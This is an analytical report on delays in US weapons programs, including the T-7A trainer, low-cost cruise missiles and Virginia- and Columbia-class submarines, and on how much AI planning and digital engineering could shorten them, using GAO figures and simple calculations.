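By September 2025, the program had run two of the five sled tests it needs for qualification. The Air Force approved production in the spring of 2026 without waiting for the rest. It also accepted an aircraft that cannot fly in rain because some outer panels do not seal properly, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). The software, which Boeing had said it could develop in half the time, took longer than expected. According to GAO, Boeing estimates that a usable first version of the aircraft needs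 four more incremental software releases and then another release.

The table shows how the official dates have moved. The early 2023 dates come from Defense One and Air Force Times' *GAO blasts T-7 delays, cites tenuous Air Force-Boeing relationship* (2023), and the first date for the end of testing comes from DOT&E.

| Estimate made | Production decision | End of developmental testing | Initial operational capability |
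|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | March 2022 | – | 2024 |
| December 2021 | November 2023 | – | July 2025 (required aircraft and equipment in place) |
| Early 2023 | February 2025 | – | January or spring 2027 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2026 | July–September 2026 | 2027 |
| Mid-2026 | Made in spring 2026 | Mostly by April 2028, the rest by May 2029 | Fall 2027 |

Since 2023, the T-7A's initial operational capability has slipped by less than a year, while the end of testing has slipped by at least a year and a half over a shorter period. The gap between the two dates grew because the Air Force decided around the middle of 2025 to stop delaying the T-7A for abilities that the T-38 lacks. It now plans to start with 14 aircraft about as good as the T-38 and continue testing while students fly them.

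Air Education and Training Command, which trains the pilots, received its first T-7A on December 5, 2025. The first new pilots should fly the aircraft in the spring of 2028. Full-rate production has also been delayed, but the official in charge does not expect this to slow the smaller early batches (McDonald, 2026, *T-7A Red Hawk full-rate production delays will not affect LRIP timeline*).

### Other programs take as long

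GAO measures cycle time from the start of a program to initial operational capability. Its July 2026 assessment covers 75 major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for the most expensive weapons. Forty-three had reached that point, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take 149 months on average. The other 15 had either no date or a classified one.

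The difference of 17 months is weak evidence that development is getting slower, because slow programs stay on the unfinished list longest and push up its average. But the 149 months is only an estimate, and GAO expects further delays. Over the previous year, eight programs had postponed steps such as operational testing without moving their final date back by a similar amount.

Whether the T-7A is slow by this standard depends on the starting date. It should take about nine years from the 2018 contract, which is better than average. But Boeing already had two flying prototypes by then, and a training jet is simpler than a missile-warning satellite or a nuclear submarine. It should take about 16 years from 2011, when the Air Force began the program. GAO found in 2023 that the T-7A was nearly ten years behind its initial estimate. Part of that delay came from the Air Force's funding and priorities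 before 2018, so not all of it can fairly be blamed on digital design.

### How widely programs use digital engineering

Advocates of digital engineering can reply that the T-7A program never really tried it. The program has a digital model but plans neither a digital twin nor a digital thread, the two tools GAO looks for in particular. A digital twin is a virtual copy of the whole system that takes in real-time data from the physical one. A digital thread connects engineers, managers and users to the same changing data throughout the system's life.

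Few other programs do much better. The table gives GAO's 2026 counts of programs that have each tool or do each kind of test, or plan to.

| Tool or test | Programs |
|---|---|
| Full digital twin | 4 of 48 |
| Digital twin without real-time data | 4 of 48 |
| Full digital thread | 7 of 48 |
| Partial digital thread | 4 of 48 |
| Test of a fully digital prototype in a digital environment | 4 of 48 |
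| Test of a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions | At least 30 of 41 |
| Physical test connected to a full twin or thread | 5 of 41 |

The last two rows leave out six space programs, which cannot easily test a prototype in orbit, and one program that is mainly software. Even the four programs with full digital twins are still working out how to carry out their plans. The twin of the MQ-25, a Navy drone, receives manufacturers' data once a quarter.

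Program offices told GAO that digital twins need a large upfront investment, that manufacturers own some of the data, and that classified networks are hard to connect. AI could help translate between incompatible models and check them for errors, but it would not give the government the right to use a manufacturer's data.

Boeing's agreements with its T-7A suppliers did not secure certain data on critical safety items, which are parts whose failure could kill someone or cause major damage. The first 82 aircraft are therefore expected to fly with a "serious" airworthiness risk, according to an internal Air Force document reported by Breaking Defense. Officials stress that they lack data on the parts and have no evidence of defects. The Air Force will have to check the manufacturers one by one. AI could search their records quickly, but it could not supply measurements that the manufacturers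 never took.

A person with direct knowledge of the program told Breaking Defense that the Air Force "has no digital anything for the T-7". Rodney Stevens, the official in charge, replied that digital tools had sped up design and made the new assembly method possible. Both accounts can be true if the tools worked well for designing and assembling the aircraft but did not help with testing and maintenance.

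The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which should fly faster and farther than the Black Hawk helicopter, will be a fairer test of digital engineering. The Army chose it as a model for this approach and is developing both a digital twin and a digital thread for it. The program received two virtual prototypes in July 2025 and expects to fly a physical one for the first time in early 2028. A review in March 2024 found that production could start as much as 18 months late. The Army has since moved the planned start 18 months earlier.

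### Why physical tests remain

Simulations depend on real measurements, and engineers have extensive data on airflow in ordinary flight, which helps explain why Boeing could skip some wind-tunnel work. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the flow separates from the wing and becomes much harder to calculate. DOT&E lists high-angle tests among those that could still force changes to the T-7A's software and flight controls. Engineers can improve the model with flight data, but they have to fly the aircraft to collect it.

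Testing the T-7A also requires a long sled track and a climate chamber big enough for a whole aircraft, and there are few of either. Its first hot and cold tests, in a chamber in Florida in February 2024, revealed several problems. The second round took place 16 months later, in June 2025, although some of that time went into fixing those problems.

Rare failures need many trials. Suppose an ejection injures the pilot with probability r. The chance of n ejections in a row without an injury is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that r is below the Air Force's 5 percent limit, engineers would need enough clean ejections to satisfy:

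0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 59

At two ejections per sled test, that means 30 tests. The five qualification tests provide only ten ejections, and even a seat that injured one pilot in ten would have about a 35 percent chance of causing no injuries in ten ejections. The Air Force can manage with so few because instruments in the manikins measure the forces on the body, and engineers can use these measurements to estimate the risk of injury. Calculation therefore already replaces some testing. AI might help further by choosing the test speeds and body weights at which the seat is most likely to fail. But if engineers then redesign the seat, the earlier successful tests are weaker evidence that it is safe.

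AI could probably save the most time between tests. Boeing told Breaking Defense that the program had flown more than 350 test flights since the contract, totaling about 344 hours. That is little more than two weeks in the air over more than seven years. Engineers spend much of the rest of the time analyzing results and deciding which conditions are safe to try next. In March 2026, a backlog of this analysis at Boeing and the Air Force, made worse by a staff shortage, was delaying flights. Good AI systems could work through much of that backlog, though engineers would still have to approve the results.

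The shortage of spare parts would then limit the flights. Parts were so scarce that mechanics were taking them from some test aircraft to keep others flying. GAO blames the recent delays largely on extra engineering analysis, unfinished software and too few available aircraft. AI could speed up the analysis and software work, but more flights would wear out parts faster and leave even fewer aircraft available.

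### Are immature technology and fixed requirements to blame?

GAO argues that much of the delay in weapons programs is avoidable. Its June 2026 report on waste describes a system that rewards officials for awarding big contracts and spending the money quickly. These incentives, together with fixed requirements and immature technologies, make programs "fail slow". Leading companies review the case for each product at least every six months, so they can drop a failing idea early.

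Its best example is the F-15EX fighter. The program used the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's faster route. When it entered, its critical technologies already rated at least 7 out of 9 for maturity, which means a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. It reached full-rate production within five years.

The F-15EX shows that the Pentagon can buy a complicated aircraft quickly. It is weaker evidence that a new one can be tested quickly, because it is the latest version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, and its designers could rely on decades of earlier flights. It may also be unusual, since only one of the four programs that entered the rapid fielding route, presumably the F-15EX, has fully moved into production.

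The T-7A supports GAO's argument in another way. Boeing underbid for a fixed-price contract and had lost $3.2 billion by mid-2026, and it has argued with the Air Force over what data the contract requires. Neither problem results from the physics of flight. The Air Force also kept the program moving without new technology by initially accepting an aircraft no better than the T-38.

But requirements and testing are hard to separate. The Air Force wanted an ejection seat that would protect a wider range of body types and prevent concussions as well as disabling injuries. A looser requirement would have been easier to meet but would have left more pilots at risk of injury. Officials could use AI to estimate earlier how much delay each requirement is likely to add, but they would still have to decide how much safety or performance to give up.

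### The November 2025 reforms

The Pentagon's Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025 adopts part of this criticism. It calls for more flexible engineering methods, designs with replaceable modules, and feedback from troops to measure whether a product meets their needs. Officials would manage related weapons as a portfolio, which should make it easier to move money away from a failing program. The strategy also encourages programs to use digital threads and parts of digital twins in their decisions. A rule from December 2023 already requires digital engineering in new programs unless an official grants an exception, but it doesn't apply to the T-7A, which began earlier.

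The strategy proposes closer oversight of technology that is not ready, and plans to bring it to maturity. When GAO reported in July 2026, Pentagon policy still did not clearly require programs on the faster route to start with mature technology. GAO recommended that the policy require this, or that programs develop the immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

The reforms also need people to carry them out. Of the 48 programs that GAO questioned, 37 had lost staff. One program office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and could replace only a third of those who left. Hiring, clearing and training someone from outside government can take eight months to a year. AI could take over some of the lost staff's work much sooner than new employees could, especially reviewing documents and checking suppliers' data, but it would need access to the same restricted information.

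The strategy would also fit test plans to the size and type of each program. This could remove tests that add little, and simulation could help identify them. But cutting tests can leave a program with no room for failure. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force has reduced the flight tests of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five, and the schedule still has effectively no slack. If one of the five goes badly wrong, the program will probably not finish the others within its five-year limit.

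## New designs built quickly: the Aires Tide test vehicle and low-cost cruise missiles

Test programs like the T-7A's are slow partly because they have too few test articles. Engineers could fly more often if they could build these faster. Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle 11 feet tall, is an attempt to do this for nuclear weapons. It measures the heat and vibration a warhead would experience on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratories designed, built and tested several versions from scratch between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that normally takes about two years.

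### How two years became five months

AI shortened the work of designing the vehicle to withstand heat and stress and laying out its interior, which usually takes engineers many rounds of calculation. 3D printing shortened the manufacturing, producing the full-size body in less than six days. The researchers had a first printed prototype in January, about three months after they started, and also printed and tested smaller versions. This probably let them find mistakes in real hardware while the design was still easy to change.

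Sandia doesn't say how much of the saving came from AI and how much from printing. Printing took six days, about 4 percent of the five months, so a faster printer would make little difference now. The laboratories also had advantages unrelated to either technology. They used the government's own supercomputers and printed the final version at a government site, so they had less need to wait for contracts and suppliers.

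The official figures for the speedup are inconsistent. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, claims that producing the vehicle was "seven times faster" and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing (NNSA (2026)). Cutting two years to five months would make it 4.8 times faster. Aerospace Testing International includes flight testing in the five months, but the flights took place in May, about seven months after October. If the usual two years also include a flight, the process was a little over three times faster. NNSA may be comparing only manufacturing times.

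On May 19, a balloon lifted a half-scale version over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and dropped it. NNSA counts two successful drops that month, both from 32,000 feet. They showed that the team could fly a printed vehicle, collect data from it and recover it. They showed much less about how it would withstand a real flight. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height reaches only:

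speed = √(2 × 9.8 × 9,750) ≈ 440 meters per second

The warhead of an intercontinental missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 meters per second, with roughly 250 times as much energy per kilogram. The laboratories would have to launch the vehicle on a rocket to test it under those conditions.

Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator that is not for production. A warhead program would also have to qualify every component, including the nuclear ones, set up production, and convince the military that the weapon was safe and reliable. Building test vehicles quickly could shorten such a program if a lack of vehicles was delaying its test flights, but not if the flights were waiting for a rocket or a place at the range.

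### Two families of cheap cruise missile

Several companies have used fast design and manufacturing for weapons that they do intend to produce. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed framework agreements for ground-launched cruise missiles called Low-Cost Containerized Missiles (LCCM). It wants to buy more than 10,000 of them in three years, starting in 2027. In July it signed similar agreements for the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles (FAMM), whose missiles are launched from aircraft. The Air Force wants nearly 28,000 of those in five years, according to TWZ's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years*.

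The Air Force is aiming for about $218,000 per missile, while a JASSM costs more than $1.3 million, according to *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026). CSIS gives a JASSM price of $2.6 million, which is twice as high.

One of the new missiles is the Rapidly Adaptable Affordable Cruise Missile, or RAACM, from CoAspire, a small Virginia company. Its partner Divergent Technologies designs structures with AI, prints them and assembles them with robots. According to the companies' announcement in Defense and Munitions, Divergent delivered the first fuselages, wings and fins within 10 weeks, and complete test missiles were due to start ground testing within 14 weeks. A successful flight test followed. CoAspire already had a design for the missile when Divergent began work on the structure.

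CoAspire developed the RAACM for the Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM), an Air Force program mainly for Ukraine. The Air Force asked for proposals in August 2024 and planned to receive prototypes 14 months later, according to Defence Industry Europe's *United States speeds delivery of new ERAM cruise missiles to Ukraine*. Divergent may have saved a lot of time compared with ordinary manufacturing, but ten weeks is about a sixth of those 14 months, so making the structures instantly would have shortened the program by only about another two months.

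Anduril's Barracuda-500M has the most ambitious delivery schedule. In a release carried by ASDNews (2026), the company promises the Army at least 3,000 ground-launched missiles over three years, with the first arriving in the first half of 2027. That would be roughly 8 to 13 months after the May 2026 agreement, compared with 34 months from contract to first delivery for a Tomahawk.

These two periods start at different points. The Barracuda agreement was not yet a production contract, and Anduril had been working on the missile for years. It says it first flew a version dropped from a cargo aircraft in September 2024. If Anduril keeps to its schedule, the first ground-launched deliveries will come 28 to 33 months after that flight. Even so, it would have finished developing a new missile and started deliveries in about the time the Navy waits for a missile of an old design.

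At a production rate of 1,000 missiles a year, cutting the lead time from 34 months to 12 would reduce the number in process from about 2,830 to 1,000, by Little's law. A decision to increase production would also take effect almost two years sooner.

### Changing what has to be built

CSIS argues that missiles like the Tomahawk were built for performance and were not designed or funded for production at scale. To build more of them, a manufacturer needs more of the same motors, seekers and skilled assemblers. A new design can avoid some of these needs.

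The RAACM and the Barracuda have small jet engines, so the air-launched versions don't need solid rocket motors, which are among the parts in shortest supply in the missile industry. But the ground-launched Barracuda also needs a booster to get into the air, according to Defence Blog's *Anduril successfully tests surface-launched Barracuda-500 missile*, and such boosters are usually solid rocket motors.

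Designers can also loosen tolerances, the permitted errors in a part's dimensions. Suppose the parts from a machine vary around the right size with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm. Loosening the tolerance from 0.05 mm to 0.10 mm either way raises the share of acceptable parts from about 68 percent to about 95 percent, so the same machine makes about 40 percent more usable parts. Factories with less precise machines may also be able to make them.

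A simpler missile can be made in more places. Anduril, for example, plans to build the Barracuda-500M at an existing state-owned plant in Bydgoszcz, Poland, according to Janes. Divergent's system generates manufacturing instructions from the digital design and assigns them to whichever machine is available, so a design change may need little new tooling.

Standard connections between components can make a missile easier to change. In September 2026, an Air Force laboratory certified that the Barracuda-M family complied with the service's open standard for weapons, after a four-day independent trial (Satam, 2026, *AFRL Certifies Anduril's Barracuda-M as Open Systems Architecture Compliant*). With such a standard, a manufacturer that can no longer get a component from its supplier should be able to fit a different one without redesigning the whole missile, though it would still have to test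 the replacement. The trial did not measure how well the missile performs in combat.

These choices can save much more time than faster design alone. In the invented program from the first section, AI cut the requirement, design and contract to 4.8 months but left 14 for the budget and 58 for the physical stages. If an easier design reduces the physical stages to a fraction k of their former length, then:

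new time = 4.8 + 14 + 58k

If k is one half, meaning the design is twice as easy to build, test and learn to use, the program takes 47.8 months instead of 76.8. That saves 29 months, far more than the 4.8 months that could still be saved on paperwork and design. If AI can find such designs, this is probably how it can save the most time in weapons production. It could compare thousands of versions of a missile against what suppliers have in stock, and prepare a second version around a different engine in case the first engine is in short supply.

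There is little evidence so far of how much AI has contributed. Divergent credits its software with quickly finding a structure that was cheap to make and had plenty of room for fuel, but it gives no comparison with engineers working without AI. The Air Force had also made suitability for cheap mass production one of the design criteria from the start, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, and Anduril and three other companies received contracts to build and fly a test vehicle within the year. Small drones are even quicker to develop, and the LUCAS attack drone, a copy of an Iranian design, took 18 months. Much of the time saved on all these weapons seems to come from accepting a simpler weapon.

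The military is now trying the same approach with interceptors, which are harder to simplify because they must hit a fast target. The Army wants one that costs less than $1 million. It asked industry for information in May 2026 and hoped for a first live firing that fall, according to CSIS. It is also dividing the interceptor into sections and buying the rights to their designs, so that a single manufacturer is less likely to hold up production. Lockheed Martin has announced a Patriot interceptor that should cost less than half as much as the PAC-3 MSE.

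### What a cheap missile gives up

The Barracuda's largest disadvantage compared with the JASSM is its smaller payload. The ground-launched Barracuda carries a 100-pound munition more than 500 nautical miles, according to company figures in Army Times' *US Army to receive thousands of Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in Anduril deal* (2026). A JASSM carries 1,000 pounds. Ten Barracudas, at $218,000 each, would deliver the same weight for about $2.2 million, which is more than Scanlon's figure for the price of one JASSM but less than CSIS's.

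This comparison understates the value of small missiles against some targets. Destroying a parked aircraft or a radar does not take 1,000 pounds of explosive, and ten small missiles can hit ten such targets. But small warheads may do little damage to a bunker or a bridge, however many are available.

The Rusty Dagger, a missile made by the California company Zone 5, can reach 500 nautical miles at medium altitude but only 300 at low altitude, where radar is less likely to detect it, according to Naval News' *Inside Ukraine's Long-Range Strike Campaign with the AGM-188A Rusty Dagger*. CoAspire claims a range of more than 1,800 km for a longer-range version of its low-cost missile, the RAACM, but the payload of the ground-launched version is undisclosed, according to Missile Matters' *The United States is Betting Big on Affordable Missiles*.

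Survivability matters less when a missile is cheap, provided its warhead can destroy the target. If 80 percent of JASSMs get through, at $1.3 million each, every one that arrives costs about $1.6 million. A $218,000 missile would match that cost even if only 13 percent got through. But the attacker would need to launch about six times as many, which requires more aircraft or launchers and more factory output.

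Early combat evidence is favorable but limited. Naval News reports that all the Rusty Daggers in one recent Ukrainian strike reached their target. It doesn't give the number of missiles, and one strike is weak evidence of how they would perform against other defenses. The Pentagon intends the new missiles to complement the expensive ones, according to TWZ's *10,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Three Years Procurement Plan* (2026).

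### Tests and deliveries so far

By July 2026, Zone 5 had started delivering Rusty Daggers to Ukraine, less than two years after the Air Force asked for proposals. The RAACM had its first test from an aircraft in August 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Cruise Missile Developed for Ukraine Under ERAM Program Tested on F-16*. The three versions of the Barracuda are each at a different stage.

| Missile | Tests | Deliveries | Source of the information |
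|---|---|---|---|
| RAACM, air-launched | Flights since August 2025 | 2026 plan for Ukraine, shared with Rusty Dagger | Makers and press |
| Rusty Dagger, air-launched | Flights on an F-16, then combat | Begun by July 2026 | Maker and press |
| Barracuda, dropped from cargo aircraft | Dozens of flights since September 2024 | Planned from 2027 | Maker |
| Barracuda, carried under a wing | First ground and flight tests still to come in July 2026 | Planned from 2027 | Maker |
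| Barracuda, ground-launched | First prototype test completed | Planned from the first half of 2027 | Maker |

The Pentagon has not finished its own assessment. It planned to start buying test missiles from all four LCCM companies in June 2026, and the armed services will then judge whether the missiles are useful. Quwa reports that the Army has since fired a containerized low-cost missile at White Sands in New Mexico. The air-launched missiles still had to complete testing and qualification when the Pentagon signed the July agreements. A failure could use up much of the time the companies have saved.

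Production for Ukraine is the best available test of the output targets. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine to Receive 840 US ERAM Cruise Missiles* that an Air Force plan called for 10 ERAM missiles in October 2025 and another 840 in October 2026. But the Pentagon expected to make about 1,000 in two years, or 42 a month, according to Kyiv Post's *US Successfully Tests Ukraine-Bound ERAM Missile as Deliveries Near*. At that rate, 840 missiles would take 20 months. It is unclear how many had arrived by the October deadline.

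The new American orders would require much higher production rates. The FAMM plan averages about 470 missiles a month over five years, eleven times the expected rate for Ukraine, and LCCM would add almost 280 a month. Zone 5 was still expanding production in October 2026, when it first showed a ground-launched Rusty Dagger (Newdick and Trevithick, 2026, *Ground-Launched Rusty Dagger Low-Cost Cruise Missile Seen For The First Time*).

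Anduril's promise to the Army looks achievable because it doesn't depend on a new plant. The company told Defense Daily that its factory in Costa Mesa, California, can make up to 2,000 Barracuda-500s a year. That is twice the minimum in the LCCM agreement. Anduril had earlier claimed it could reach a rate of 5,000 a year by the end of 2026, but that depended on more capacity elsewhere. It planned to start making the missile at its new plant in Ohio by the end of 2026, according to Free Press. The plant had just over 300 employees in October, according to a company figure in J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026).

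### Money and shared suppliers

The first large FAMM order depends on Congress. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $355 million for 1,000 missiles, $300 million of which relied on the same kind of reconciliation bill as the Patriot order. The Department of War will award the long-term contracts only after the missiles pass their tests and win a competition.

The request also works out to $355,000 per missile, well above the $218,000 target. The five-year plan costs more than $12 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Missile Program Could Pair with Air Force's Affordable Munitions Push*, or about $430,000 per missile. Start-up costs and longer-range versions may account for some of the difference. Ukraine's purchase of 3,350 missiles for $850 million comes to about $254,000 each, closer to the target.

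The LCCM agreements fix unit prices for 2027 through 2029, before anyone has built these missiles by the thousand. If costs exceed those prices, the companies will have to absorb the loss, as Boeing did with the T-7A. CoAspire is much smaller than Boeing and could find that difficult.

The manufacturers also compete for parts. CoAspire has 56 first-tier suppliers, which can have their own suppliers. The engine maker PBS Aerospace works with Zone 5 and also makes engines for Ukrainian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *PBS Aerospace and Zone 5 Launch Joint Rocket Initiative for Ukraine*. The Navy has started buying versions of the Rusty Dagger and the longer-range RAACM for another program. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Picks CoAspire For International Missile Program* describes that program as a quick way to supply foreign partners.

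If the Air Force bought 8,000 FAMM missiles a year, the maximum that Anduril says it intends, and LCCM added over 3,000, the companies would need more than 11,000 small jet engines a year. AI could help them adapt a missile to a different engine within weeks, but they would still have to flight-test the new combination, and the new engine's maker would need enough capacity to supply them.

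## Submarine yards and Ship OS: AI planning where skilled workers are scarce

Designers can loosen a cheap missile's tolerances and shrink its warhead so that more factories can build it. They have much less freedom to do this with a nuclear submarine, because one bad weld can endanger the whole crew. Only two American companies can build nuclear submarines: General Dynamics Electric Boat, in Connecticut and Rhode Island, and Newport News Shipbuilding, in Virginia. In December 2025 the US Navy announced that it would give both an AI planning system called Ship OS. In trials, the system cut some planning tasks from weeks to minutes, but in October 2026 the yards were still building attack submarines at little more than half the rate the Navy wants.

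### How many submarines, and how late

The Virginia class, the Navy's current attack submarine, hunts ships and other submarines and can fire Tomahawk missiles. The Navy bought two a year from fiscal 2011 to 2024, but the yards have never built them that fast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026). Production reached about 1.9 a year before the pandemic and had fallen to 1.13 by the end of 2024. The latest figure, in Shephard's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*, is 1.1 to 1.2. The Navy wants 2.0 a year and later 2.33, partly to replace three to five boats it plans to sell to Australia.

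Recent deliveries look better than these rates, but a few boats can finish close together after years of slow progress. The official rate seems to measure the pace of work on all the boats under construction. *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the Navy received two Virginias in 2025 and expects two more by about January 2027, which would make four in 14 months. GAO found that both boats delivered in 2025 were more than three years late.

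Judging by their hull numbers, the Navy bought those two boats in fiscal 2017, so each took eight or nine years from purchase to delivery. Newer boats may take longer. Expected deliveries of the first ten boats in the next version, Block V, have slipped by an average of almost three years since the Navy signed the contract.

In July 2026 the U.S. Navy had 26 Virginia-class submarines in service and 23 still to come, including those under construction. The yards would need 20 years to finish the 23 at 1.15 a year, or eleven and a half years at two a year.

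The yards also have to build the Columbia class, which will carry nuclear ballistic missiles and is the Navy's top priority. The first boat was due in 2027. The official estimate is now March 2029, but the builders hope to finish more than a year earlier. Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, who oversees the Pentagon's submarine programs, called the 2028 target a "wicked heavy lift" in Breaking Defense's *Delivering first Columbia-class sub in 2028 will prove ‘wicked heavy lift’* (2026). The Navy bought the boat in a fiscal year that began a little over five years before February 2026, when it was about 65 percent complete. At that average pace, it would be finished around the end of 2028, but the last stage includes tests that often reveal problems in the first boat of a class.

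Counting boats understates how much the work has to grow. The Congressional Research Service treats an ordinary Virginia as one unit of work, a newer Virginia with extra missile tubes as 1.25 and a Columbia as 2.5. One Columbia and two of the newer Virginias a year therefore come to:

2.5 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 5 units

Before 2011, the yards and their suppliers produced about one unit a year. The Navy had planned to reach five a year by 2028, but its May 2026 shipbuilding plan now aims for fiscal 2031, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System*.

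### Hiring is faster than learning

The Navy estimates that it will need 250,000 more skilled shipbuilding workers over a decade, or 25,000 a year, according to Business Insider's *Young Submarine Workers Are Leaving for Less Demanding Jobs* (2026). A training center that opened in Virginia in January 2025 can graduate 1,000 a year. Six regional programs have placed more than 15,000 people in maritime jobs since 2021.

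Attrition at the big yards averages 10 to 20 percent a year and reaches 30 percent or more in some critical trades. It is highest in the first year, when workers find that they can earn similar money somewhere warmer and less cramped, such as a data center. Meanwhile, 27 percent of the maritime workforce is over 55.

Attrition matters so much because these trades take years to learn. An American pipefitter's apprenticeship typically lasts four or five years, and work on a reactor's systems requires further qualifications. If a share *a* of a group of recruits leaves each year, the share still there after four years is:

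share remaining = (1 − a)⁴

| Attrition per year | Still there after four years | Recruits needed for 100 experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 152 |
| 20% | 41% | 244 |
| 30% | 24% | 416 |

Cutting attrition from 20 to 10 percent would therefore produce as many experienced workers as hiring 60 percent more recruits, and it would take less of the instructors' time.

Inexperienced workers also make more mistakes. Suppose a share *f* of welds fails inspection, and each repair takes as long as the original weld and fails as often. The total work is then 1/(1 − f) times the original amount. A 5 percent failure rate adds about 5 percent to the work, and a 20 percent rate adds 25 percent. These rates are invented, and real repairs can take longer than the original weld because workers may first have to remove equipment to reach it.

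The Navy's experience suggests that hiring alone does not solve the problem. In April 2025, Navy officials told Congress that the shipbuilders had increased hiring by 41 percent in 2023 and exceeded their hiring targets in 2024, but the production rate had still not risen as expected. The officials blamed the workforce, late parts and work that was not done right the first time.

Higher pay helps shipyards recruit and keep workers, but some of those workers come from other yards. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, told Congress in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (2026) that one submarine builder had already seen better recruiting and retention after the Navy paid for raises. But a company that builds ships for the Coast Guard told GAO that it had lost several workers in two weeks to a nearby shipyard that had raised wages with the Navy's help.

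Late parts can hold up submarine construction even where a yard has enough workers. About 70 percent of the critical suppliers are sole-source, and when one is late, workers have to build things in the wrong order or wait. Although skilled workers are scarce across the industry, GAO reports that Electric Boat's yard in Groton, Connecticut, had an underused workforce compared with the builders' other sites.

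Gossrow reports nearly 29 million hours of submarine construction in 2026, up 32 percent from 22 million the year before. The extra hours have not yet raised the Virginia production rate, perhaps because many of them went into Columbias, or because new workers need more hours for the same job.

### Ship OS and its trials

Ship OS is a Navy system built on commercial software from Palantir, which also makes the Maven targeting system. The Navy announced a $448 million investment in it on December 9, 2025. The system combines data from the yards' and suppliers' existing databases to show parts, schedules and work in one place. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* (2025), Ship OS grew out of earlier trials called "Warp Speed for Warships".

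The two best-known results come from the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). At Electric Boat, submarine schedule planning fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, a government yard in Maine that repairs submarines, material reviews fell from weeks to under an hour.

The contract also has goals for physical deliveries. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* reports that much of Palantir's pay depends on measurable results, such as getting a certain valve delivered in 10 months instead of 12. This example is a target that would earn payment, not evidence that any valve has arrived sooner.

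| Task | Before | After | Reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule planning at Electric Boat | 160 hours | Under 10 minutes | 99.9% | Trial result |
| Material review at Portsmouth | Weeks | Under 1 hour | About 99% or more | Trial result |
| Delivery of one valve | 12 months | 10 months | 17% | Example of a goal |

A year after the announcement, no published figure shows that Ship OS has made a part or a submarine arrive sooner. The May 2026 shipbuilding plan repeated the trial results from 2025. *Navy Shipbuilding Plan Signals Industrial Shift*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says, without giving numbers, that the Navy also cites fewer production bottlenecks.

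Total submarine maintenance delays fell from 1,400 days in fiscal 2024 to 800 in fiscal 2025 and 500 so far in fiscal 2026, but it is hard to credit Ship OS with much of this. The larger fall came before the Navy launched the system, although trials had started by then. Every attack submarine under repair at Portsmouth is now on or ahead of schedule, but so is every one at Pearl Harbor, and some of those schedules have been revised. Gaucher pointed to three years of buying spare parts in advance, simpler contracts, and supplier certification that now takes up to 60 percent less time in some areas.

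### Planning's share of the delay

The valve gives a rough idea of how much of a part's lead time better planning might remove. Suppose Ship OS speeds up the planning and paperwork for the valve by a factor of 960, as it did for the schedule at Electric Boat, and changes nothing else. If the valve then takes 10 months instead of 12, Amdahl's law gives:

10/12 = (1 − p) + p/960, so p ≈ 0.17

Planning and paperwork would take about two of the twelve months. The other ten would go to casting, machining, testing and waiting for materials or machines.

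This estimate depends on a single example, and Palantir had good reason to choose a goal it could meet, so the real share may be larger. Better scheduling might also shorten the wait for a machine, which the calculation counts as physical work. But the valve could be an unusually favorable case, and getting a valve earlier speeds up a submarine only if that valve was holding up the work.

If the same 17 percent reduction applied to a whole submarine's critical path, a nine-year build would take seven and a half years. The year and a half saved would be about half of the three-year delay on the boats delivered in 2025. But the Navy would need similar savings on almost every part and task that determines the delivery date. It plans to connect only about 100 suppliers to Ship OS at first, starting with critical ones. That is less than 1 percent of the total, which the Congressional Research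 Service puts at about 16,000 and Gossrow at about 27,000.

Saving the planners' time would help little by comparison. If a hundred teams each spent 160 hours a month making a plan, eliminating that work would save 192,000 hours a year, equal to 0.7 percent of the hours spent on construction. The planners also couldn't move straight into skilled trades such as welding.

Contract paperwork also runs late. The Navy planned to order the latest group of Virginia-class submarines in November 2024 but didn't order them until July 2026, as part of a $76.6 billion package with five Columbias. AI could have drafted and checked the documents much faster, but it probably couldn't have settled the argument over price. The delay probably hurt suppliers waiting for new orders more than the yards, which still had 14 previously ordered Virginias to finish.

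### Better sequencing

The best argument for Ship OS is that faster planning lets a yard change its plans more often. Suppose 20 people are about to install a pump and the pipes around it when the yard learns that the pump will arrive six weeks late. If a new schedule takes four weeks to produce, most of the delay will have passed before the crew gets new instructions. If it takes ten minutes, a supervisor can move them that morning to a compartment where the parts have arrived.

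Twenty people work 4,800 hours in six weeks. If the new plan saves half of those hours, the 2,400 hours saved are 15 times the planning work it replaces. A small cut in planning hours might therefore bring a much larger gain in production.

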